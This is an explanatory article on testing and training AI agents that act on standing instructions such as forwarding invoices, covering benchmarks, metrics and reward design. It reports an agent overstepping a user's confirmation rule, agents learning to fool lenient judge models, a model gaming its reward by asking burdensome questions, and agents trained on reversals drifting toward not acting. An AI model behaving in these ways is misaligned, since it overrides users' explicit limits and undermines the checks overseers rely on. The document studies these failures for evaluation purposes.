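> Acme's October statement arrived at 10:42. I treated it as an invoice because it shows a payment due by 30 November. It is in your outbox, addressed to Dana, and will go out at 11:42. You can press Cancel to stop it. If you tell me that Acme's statements don't count as invoices, I'll leave them out from now on.

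A message like "Ran successfully" would leave all of this out, but technical detail can be just as unhelpful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found 31 in which approval prompts were uninformative, often because they showed a command but not its effect on the files. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) became less careful with familiar prompts. The study recommends showing important actions, unexpected behavior, the resources the agent used and whether the user can recover from a mistake.

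The user would soon stop reading full reports on each of forty invoices a month. The agent can list routine invoices in a weekly summary and report at once when it has made a doubtful choice that the user can still reverse. It should also report when it holds something back, as it might with the recruitment invoice.

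## Testing and training the interpretation

If an agent reports each time it acts on a standing instruction, the user can correct its misreadings one at a time. To find out beforehand how often the agent will misread such instructions, a developer has to test it on many events, including many where it should do nothing.

### What to measure

A test of "Whenever a client emails an invoice, forward it to Dana" needs at least six measures.

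| Measure | For the invoice instruction |
|---|---|
| Wanted firings made | The share of invoices meant for Dana that the agent forwards |
| Misfires | How many emails it forwards that the user would have kept back |
| Duplicates | How many invoices it forwards more than once |
| Lateness | How long an invoice waits before the agent forwards it |
| Correct silence | The share of look-alikes, such as price quotes, that it leaves alone |
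| Correct retirement | Whether it stops when the instruction ends, and not before |

The agent's questions need a separate count, since an agent that asks about every email would make no misfires at all.

In Zhang and colleagues' test of purchasing plans, software sorted every mistake into one of six types: repeating a finished step, carrying out a cancelled one, acting too early, leaving out a step that was due, doing a step nobody had requested, or refusing to redo a step when the user ordered it. Each step had its own code, and the software only looked for the code, so no model had to judge the replies. Refused redos are easy to forget when designing a test. An agent that never sends an invoice twice makes no duplicate errors, but it fails the user who writes "Dana lost it, please send it again".

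The simplest way to combine all this into one score is to take the share of emails that the agent handles correctly, but if 200 emails arrive in a day and two are invoices, an agent that never forwards anything gets 99%. PM-Bench avoids this problem by using F1, which ignores correct silences. Liu and Gabriel chose F1 because precision alone favors agents that rarely act, while the share of due tasks carried out favors agents that act all the time.

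F1 still weights a misfire and a missed firing equally. Suppose 30 invoices are due. An agent that forwards 20 of them and nothing else scores 80%, and so does an agent that forwards all 30 along with 15 emails it should have kept back. For the clinic's fridge alarm, an agent that fires too often is clearly better than one that misses some alarms. For emails that may contain something Dana shouldn't see, most users would prefer the agent that misses a third of the invoices.

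An average can also hide poor results on the cases that matter most. PM-Bench's eight models averaged 65.1% with the optional heartbeat, but they carried out only 50.0% of the tasks they had to remember from an earlier day, and 44.4% of those affected by a change of plan, such as a new time. These results matter here because standing instructions nearly always last more than a day, and many change.

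### Six cases and their twins

For a small test, suppose the user adds two sentences to the invoice instruction: "Leave out Acme's, because I pay those myself. Stop once the new accounting system is running." The table has six cases, each paired with a variant that differs in one circumstance.

| Case | What arrives | Expected | Change in the twin | Expected for the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain match | A client's invoice for March | Forward it | The sender has never been a client | Don't forward it |
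| Duplicate | The March invoice again, "in case you missed it" | Do nothing | The client has corrected the amount | Forward it |
| Near miss | A price quote laid out like an invoice | Do nothing | It asks for payment by 30 April for work already done | Forward it |
| Exception | An invoice from Acme | Do nothing | Another client's invoice mentions Acme as a supplier | Forward it |
| Changed circumstance | An invoice, after Dana has returned three with the note "this is Lee's now" | Ask the user | Dana returned them because the files wouldn't open, and the client has fixed that | Forward it |
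| Finished purpose | An invoice, a week after the accounting system started running | Do nothing, end the rule and tell the user | The launch has slipped to June | Forward it |

Without the twins, an agent that ignores all its mail would correctly forward nothing in four of the six cases. The twins let a developer count a pair as passed only if the agent gets both versions right, so an agent that always does nothing, always forwards or always asks passes none of the six pairs. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea in TriggerBench, where the user may already have taken the cello out of the taxi.

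The cases also have to arrive in a realistic order, mixed in with ordinary mail. The duplicate should come after the agent has handled the original. The case where the instruction has already served its purpose should come months into the simulation, when the end condition is far back in the agent's records. Some invoices should arrive in emails that also ask for something else. The developer should run the whole sequence several times, because the same model may decide differently each time.

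Every case must also be solvable. PM-Bench's generator discards a simulated week if a task depends on a trigger that never appears, or if a change of plan moves a task to an impossible time. In the invoice test, Dana's notes have to be somewhere the agent can read them, because no agent could pass if Dana told only the user.

### When people disagree about the right answer

The expected answers in the table are one person's opinion, and some are debatable. A sensible assistant might forward the first Acme invoice anyway if it was addressed to Dana by name. So the developer needs to ask other people what answers they would expect.

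In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this for a program that watches what someone does on a computer and offers help. Three annotators judged each suggestion and could accept it, reject it, or reject all the suggestions for that moment because nothing called for help. The majority decided, and the annotators agreed on about 92% of the test set.

For the invoice test, a majority vote would throw away useful information. A better procedure would be:

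1. Show each judge the instruction and everything the agent could have seen by that moment, and nothing from later.
2. Have the judge choose between forwarding, doing nothing and asking, without seeing the other answers.
3. Ask how much harm each of the other two choices would do.
4. Keep all the answers. If nine of ten judges agree, that is the expected answer. If six would ask and four would forward, accept either and penalize only doing nothing.

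Judges may disagree even when the user knows what they want, because each judge may be confident in an answer that fits their own office. If the instruction comes from a real user, that user's answer should decide what was wanted, and the spread of the other answers shows how much an agent could have known.

Timing often has more than one right answer too. Ding, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProActor*, studied agents that listen to a conversation, for example between a customer and a support worker, and prepare software actions for it. They used a language model to mark a range of turns at which each action would be suitable, where earlier work had often marked a single turn. The model had access to the whole conversation, including later turns. This helps the model find opportunities, but it can also lead the model to mark an action as suitable before anyone in the conversation could have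 known that it was. Ding and colleagues also describe how people could mark the earliest acceptable moment and, optionally, the full range. For a standing instruction, the earliest moment matters as much as the deadline. If the instruction is "when the client approves the design, send the invoice", sending the invoice a day before the approval is a serious mistake.

### Events that arrive while the agent works

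Most agent benchmarks pause the environment while the agent is thinking. *ARE* (Agents Research Environments, 2025) is a Meta platform for building tests in which time keeps passing. In the simulated smartphone it introduced, new messages can arrive while the agent is working on something else.

In one example, the agent has used a chat app to ask the user's mother for the family's streaming password. The user then asks the agent to pass it on to the father "as soon as I receive the password from my mother". The agent looks in the chat app, but the mother sends the password by email. A notification about the email reaches the agent before its next step, so it stops searching the chats and forwards the password.

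The developer can choose which events produce a notification. At the lowest setting, the agent receives only the user's messages and has to check for everything else. At the middle setting, it is also notified of new emails, messages and calendar events, and at the highest it is notified of every event. The same task can therefore test either whether the agent reacts to an event or whether it remembers to look for one.

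Using this platform, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, built 1,120 scenarios with 12 apps. They fall into seven types:

- Execution: carry out many changes in the right order, such as updating the ages of certain contacts.
- Search: combine information from several places, for example to find the city where most of the user's friends live.
- Ambiguity: notice that a request is unclear, contradictory or impossible, and ask about it.
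- Adaptability: respond to later events, such as a friend who suggests a different time for a viewing.
- Time: act by a deadline. In one task, the agent messages colleagues about who should order a cab, and orders one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.
- Noise: cope with failing tools and irrelevant events.
- Agent2Agent: work through other agents that control the apps.

Software checks every action that changes something against a list of the necessary actions. The agent can read freely, but it fails if it leaves out a change, makes an extra one or acts outside the allowed time. The software's results matched human labels on 98% of 450 runs.

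GPT-5 with high reasoning effort got the best overall score, 42.1%, but it failed every time-dependent task. More reasoning made GPT-5 better at carrying out requests and worse at doing so on time:

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Execution tasks | Time tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

To check whether slowness caused the low scores, Froger and colleagues reran the time tasks as if the models answered instantly. GPT-5 with high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slowness therefore caused much of the problem, but both models still failed most of the tasks when speed didn't matter.

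These models are all from 2025, and the scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The trade-off is likely to last longer, since an agent will always have to decide how long to think before a deadline. It matters less for invoices, which can usually wait an hour, than for a rule to cancel a taxi when a flight is late.

Gaia2 also leaves out much of what makes an instruction a standing one. Its example tasks are jobs that finish, and an agent that forwards the password twice gets the same pass-or-fail result as one that never forwards it. A good score on Gaia2 therefore doesn't show how an agent would handle the fortieth invoice, or an invoice that arrives after the rule has ended.

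### Following the instruction and getting the right result

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, September 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, a test that covers longer periods and checks whether the agent goes further than the user wants. It has ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days. Each scenario has three versions of the simulated user, who differ in whether they want the agent to prepare something, suggest it or just do it. Sometimes the need has already passed and the agent should do nothing.

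Claude Opus 5 scored highest of nine models, with 65.1 out of 100 for useful and correct work, but it went exactly as far as the user wanted in only 52.4% of cases. The other models did so in 39% to 51% of cases. The main runs had reasoning turned off. In a separate run, giving GPT-5.6 Sol more reasoning raised its work score from 50.0 to 58.9, while its results on trust levelled off.

The researchers also had 30 people read week-long logs of an agent's behavior. In one log, a user taking a language class gives the agent a standing instruction: "Always get my confirmation before you add any review session or reminder." On day 2, the agent proposes a session and waits for a yes. On day 4, it adds a session and a reminder without asking, then reports what it did. The session is useful and conflicts with nothing in the calendar.

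The readers didn't pass the agent on both days, though a test that checked only the calendar would have. When an agent went from respecting the user's wishes to overstepping them, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. When it went back to respecting them, trust rose by only 1.27. In logs where the agent overstepped once and then behaved properly again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though readers rated the last action 4.71 for appropriateness. They were judging someone else's agent from a log, so the exact figures may not carry over to people's own agents. Still, a test of standing instructions should record whether the agent asked when told to, separately from whether the result was right.

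### Training methods that researchers have tried

The most direct way to train an agent is to collect people's verdicts and have the model imitate them. Lu and colleagues went through these steps:

1. Software recorded what people did on their computers, such as the programs they used and the pages they visited.
2. With these records as a guide, a language model invented thousands of similar events.
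3. Nine language models suggested tasks that the user might want done, and the three annotators accepted or rejected them.
4. The researchers trained a small model on the verdicts, so that it could stand in for the annotators. This is called a reward model. It agreed with the majority on 110 of 120 new cases. GPT-4o agreed on only 61, because it approved of almost any offer of help.
5. They trained two small models to make suggestions, using 6,790 invented events.

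The gains were modest. One of the small models, Qwen2-7B, made unwanted suggestions 56.0% of the time before training and 50.2% afterward, about the same as GPT-4o. The reward model also graded this test, so the results would not have revealed any errors in its judgment. Bei and colleagues later tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same benchmark with their system for remembering intentions and reported a 39% rate of unwanted suggestions. With the system, the model missed 6% of the occasions for help, compared with 88% without it.

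Lu and colleagues also tried showing the reward model's verdict to a model before it made its final suggestion. GPT-4o-mini's unwanted suggestions fell from 64.7% to 36.5%, but the share of real needs it met fell from 100% to 55%. After a rejection, the models tended to make no suggestion instead of finding a better one.

Ding and colleagues point out that imitation works poorly for timing because it penalizes a model for acting at any moment other than the labeled one, even a better one. They used reinforcement learning instead. At each turn of a conversation, the model produced several answers, and a program scored each one for choosing the right action with the right details, for acting in time, or for both. Training then made the answers that scored above the average for that turn more likely. Scoring whole conversations worked less well, since after more than twenty turns it is hard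 to tell which action led to the score.

The results on customer-service conversations show why the measures need to be kept separate. The timing score is the share of proposed actions that came before the end of the suitable range, and a faulty trigger is an action the model called ready outside the marked range.

| Model | Timing score | Faulty triggers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with reasoning | 16.4% | 1.7% |
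| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained, no reasoning | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to imitate the labels | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reinforcement learning | 25.2% | 10.9% |

Reinforcement learning gave the best timing score, but the model acted wrongly more often. The timing score sets no earliest time for an action, so one taken far too early still gets full marks. The better timing may be worth the extra wrong actions when the agent only proposes actions to a support worker, as it does here. GPT-5.1 would be safer for an agent that sends invoices by itself, despite its lower timing score.

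Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning to teach a model when to ask questions. A language model rewrote precise descriptions of coding and research tasks to make them vague. A simulated user kept the precise version and answered the agent's questions from it. The agent earned a reward for solving the task and another for following the user's preferences, such as asking only at the beginning. It also gained 0.05 if the user could easily answer all its questions. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would have required real work from the user, such as searching the code.

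Each task appeared twelve times with a vague description and once with a precise one, so the model could learn the difference between them. In the coding tasks, the model initially asked at least one question about 50% of the vague descriptions. After training, it did so for 100% of them and still seldom asked about the precise ones. This is close to training on pairs that differ in one circumstance, though here the difference was how clearly the user had written.

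Researchers have also tried putting the guidance in words. Ding and colleagues had a judge model score answers against either general criteria or criteria written for acting at the right time. In a small run of 100 conversations, the timing criteria gave a better overall ranking. But the timing score was 23% with both, and the improvement came from choosing actions and details more accurately.

Bei and colleagues used written guidance without changing the model. After each completed test episode, one language model read the scorer's feedback and proposed reusable checks, such as whether the trigger had occurred. Before the agent could use these checks, a second language model compared them with decisions that had gone well and badly. A developer can read such checks and delete a bad one, but can't do this with a habit that training has spread across a model's weights.

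### Methods that are still proposals

None of these teams trained a model on an instruction that keeps firing for months, but their methods suggest how to do it.

The twelve invoice cases could serve as training data. A developer would write a few hundred instructions, make pairs of events for each, and reward the model only when it handled both events in a pair correctly. The changed circumstance should appear in many places, such as a calendar, an old message or an automatic reply. Otherwise the model may learn that any note from Dana means "ask". Some pairs should also differ in an irrelevant detail and have the same right answer, so that the model doesn't learn that every change matters.

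A simulated stream of events could then test what single pairs can't. The agent would receive an instruction in January and then a year of mail, during which the staff would change in May and the rule would end in October. Training should reward the agent after each email, for the reason Ding and colleagues give. But some mistakes have no effect until later. If the agent forwards an invoice and fails to record that it did, nothing goes wrong until the client resends the invoice, so the reward for the later email also has to apply to the earlier failure.

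Real users also provide evidence when they cancel a draft, recall an email or tell the agent to carry on. Lu's annotators and Sun's simulated users gave their verdicts when asked, whereas Trace2TAP used reversals to propose changes to office lighting rules. Reversals in daily use are harder to learn from because users notice wrong actions more readily than missed ones. A model that learned only from reversals would therefore gradually stop acting. An agent could correct for this by occasionally showing the user a few emails it decided not to forward.

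Finally, a developer could turn the principles for interpreting standing instructions into criteria for a judge model. "Count invoices, not emails" is specific enough for a judge to apply, but "Respect the user's purpose" is so vague that two judges could apply it to the same response and give opposite scores.

### Setting the penalty for a misfire

Any of the methods that use rewards needs a number for how bad a misfire is. Suppose 100 emails match the wording of the instruction, but the user would want the agent to act on only 20 of them. Each wanted firing earns 1 point and each misfire costs c points. An agent that always fires earns 20 − 80c. A selective agent with 18 wanted firings and 4 misfires earns 18 − 4c. The selective agent does better if

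$$18 - 4c > 20 - 80c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c > \frac{2}{76} \approx 0.026$$

So even a tiny penalty makes acting on every case a losing strategy, but a penalty above 0.026 isn't necessarily adequate. The table also includes a cautious agent that acts only on the ten clearest cases.

| Agent | Wanted firings | Misfires | F1 | Reward at c = 0.001 | Reward at c = 0.1 | Reward at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
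| Always fires | 20 | 80 | 33% | 19.9 | 12.0 | −780 |
| Selective | 18 | 4 | 86% | 18.0 | 17.6 | −22 |
| Cautious | 10 | 0 | 67% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

For the clinic's fridge, where a needless text wastes one minute and spoiled vaccines waste 1,000, c is 0.001 and the agent should always fire. For the earlier example, in which forwarding an invoice saves 10 minutes or loses 100, c is 10. The selective agent has by far the best F1, but at this value of c it is worse than no agent at all. The cautious agent does better than the selective one once c is above 2.

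A developer who uses one value of c for every instruction will therefore train an agent that acts too rarely on instructions about alarms and too often on those about messages. The developer could instead use the judges' estimates of harm to set c for each case. Ding and colleagues tried several rewards, including one whose penalty was only 0.01 times the share of faulty triggers. After training with that reward, the share was about two and a half times as high as before on the customer-service conversations, though it fell on a set of mortgage consultations.

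Sun and colleagues set a minimum reward of 0 for each session, so further bad questions don't lower the reward of a session that has already failed. With that minimum, the −22 and the −780 in the table would both become 0, and training could not teach the model that 80 misfires are worse than four.

### How an agent learns to ask too often

When Sun and colleagues removed the part of the reward that concerned questions, the model asked more and more questions that were hard to answer, as a way to get the user to do the work. The share of coding sessions without such questions fell to 38%, compared with 76% for the model trained with the full reward.

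A penalty for questions may not prevent this at first, because of how the training compares attempts. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the price quote that looks like an invoice. It forwards the quote twice, for −10 points each, asks once, for −0.2, and correctly does nothing once, for 0. The method that Sun's team used subtracts the average of the group and divides by its standard deviation, which gives:

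| Attempt | Reward | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards the quote | −10 | −1.00 |
| Forwards the quote | −10 | −1.00 |
| Asks | −0.2 | +0.98 |
| Does nothing | 0 | +1.02 |

The question was unnecessary, but training encourages it almost as strongly as the right answer because the misfires are so much worse than either. Training begins to discourage the question only when the model has nearly stopped forwarding quotes, which makes the question the worst attempt in its group. This may partly explain why, in Sun's experiment, questions the user couldn't answer became more common at first and then rarer. If a developer stops training too soon, the agent may still ask about everything.

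### Where the simulations fall short

A simulated user is always available, reads every question, and either knows the answer or admits that it doesn't. Sun and colleagues also tested their agent with 33 programmers. In the simulation, the agent had hardly ever asked questions that took real work to answer. With the programmers, it asked more of these questions than the untrained model or GPT-5 did.

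The programmers still preferred the trained agent to the untrained model, giving it an average rating of 3.75 out of 5 against 3.45. GPT-5 got 3.79, mainly because it solved more of the problems (85% against 71%). The trained agent asked at least one question in 98% of sessions, and in 79% of them the participants found the number of questions about right. Some complained that its questions were generic or that it kept asking for details they didn't have. All the participants were at a screen working on a problem, and nobody has shown that the same agent would ask at the right rate when the user is away from the screen, for example on a plane.

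Simulated time causes a different distortion. In ARE, when the agent has nothing to do but wait, the simulation jumps to the next event, so several hours can pass in minutes. This makes long tests practical but removes most of the uneventful time. PM-Bench has 81 scored tasks in 80 steps, whereas an inbox may get two invoices among 200 emails.

That difference can make a poor agent look good. Suppose an agent forwards every real invoice and mistakenly forwards 2% of everything else. In a test with 100 invoices and 100 other emails, it misfires twice, so 98% of the emails it forwards are invoices. In the real inbox, it forwards 2 invoices and about 4 other emails a day, so only a third of the emails Dana gets are invoices. A developer can correct for this by estimating the misfire rate from a large number of ordinary emails and applying it to a realistic mix.

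Slow change is harder to compress into a simulation. A simulated year can include the day Dana changes jobs, but it also has to include evidence of the change for the agent to find. In a real office, that evidence may be a slightly odd reply in May and a name missing from a meeting in June. The simulation's writer already knows that Dana has changed jobs and will tend to make the clues too obvious.

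Using models as judges saves much human work, but they tend to judge agents too generously. When Froger and colleagues had a language model alone decide whether runs had succeeded, only 53% of the runs it passed were real successes. They also report that agents can learn to fool such a judge. In Proactivity-Gym, two judge models rated Claude Opus 5 at 4.72 out of 5 for understandability and 4.60 for apparent competence, although it overstepped or fell short of what the user wanted in almost half of the cases. The judges' trust ratings followed the quality of the work, whereas the human readers' trust fell sharply after one unapproved action. An agent trained to please those judges would learn that it may add a useful calendar entry without permission.

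Before an agent gets permission to send anything, a developer could run it for a few months on a user's real mail as it arrives and only record what it would have done. The user could then review every email the agent would have forwarded and a random sample of the rest. This test can't show how Dana and the clients would have reacted to the agent's actions, because the agent never took any.
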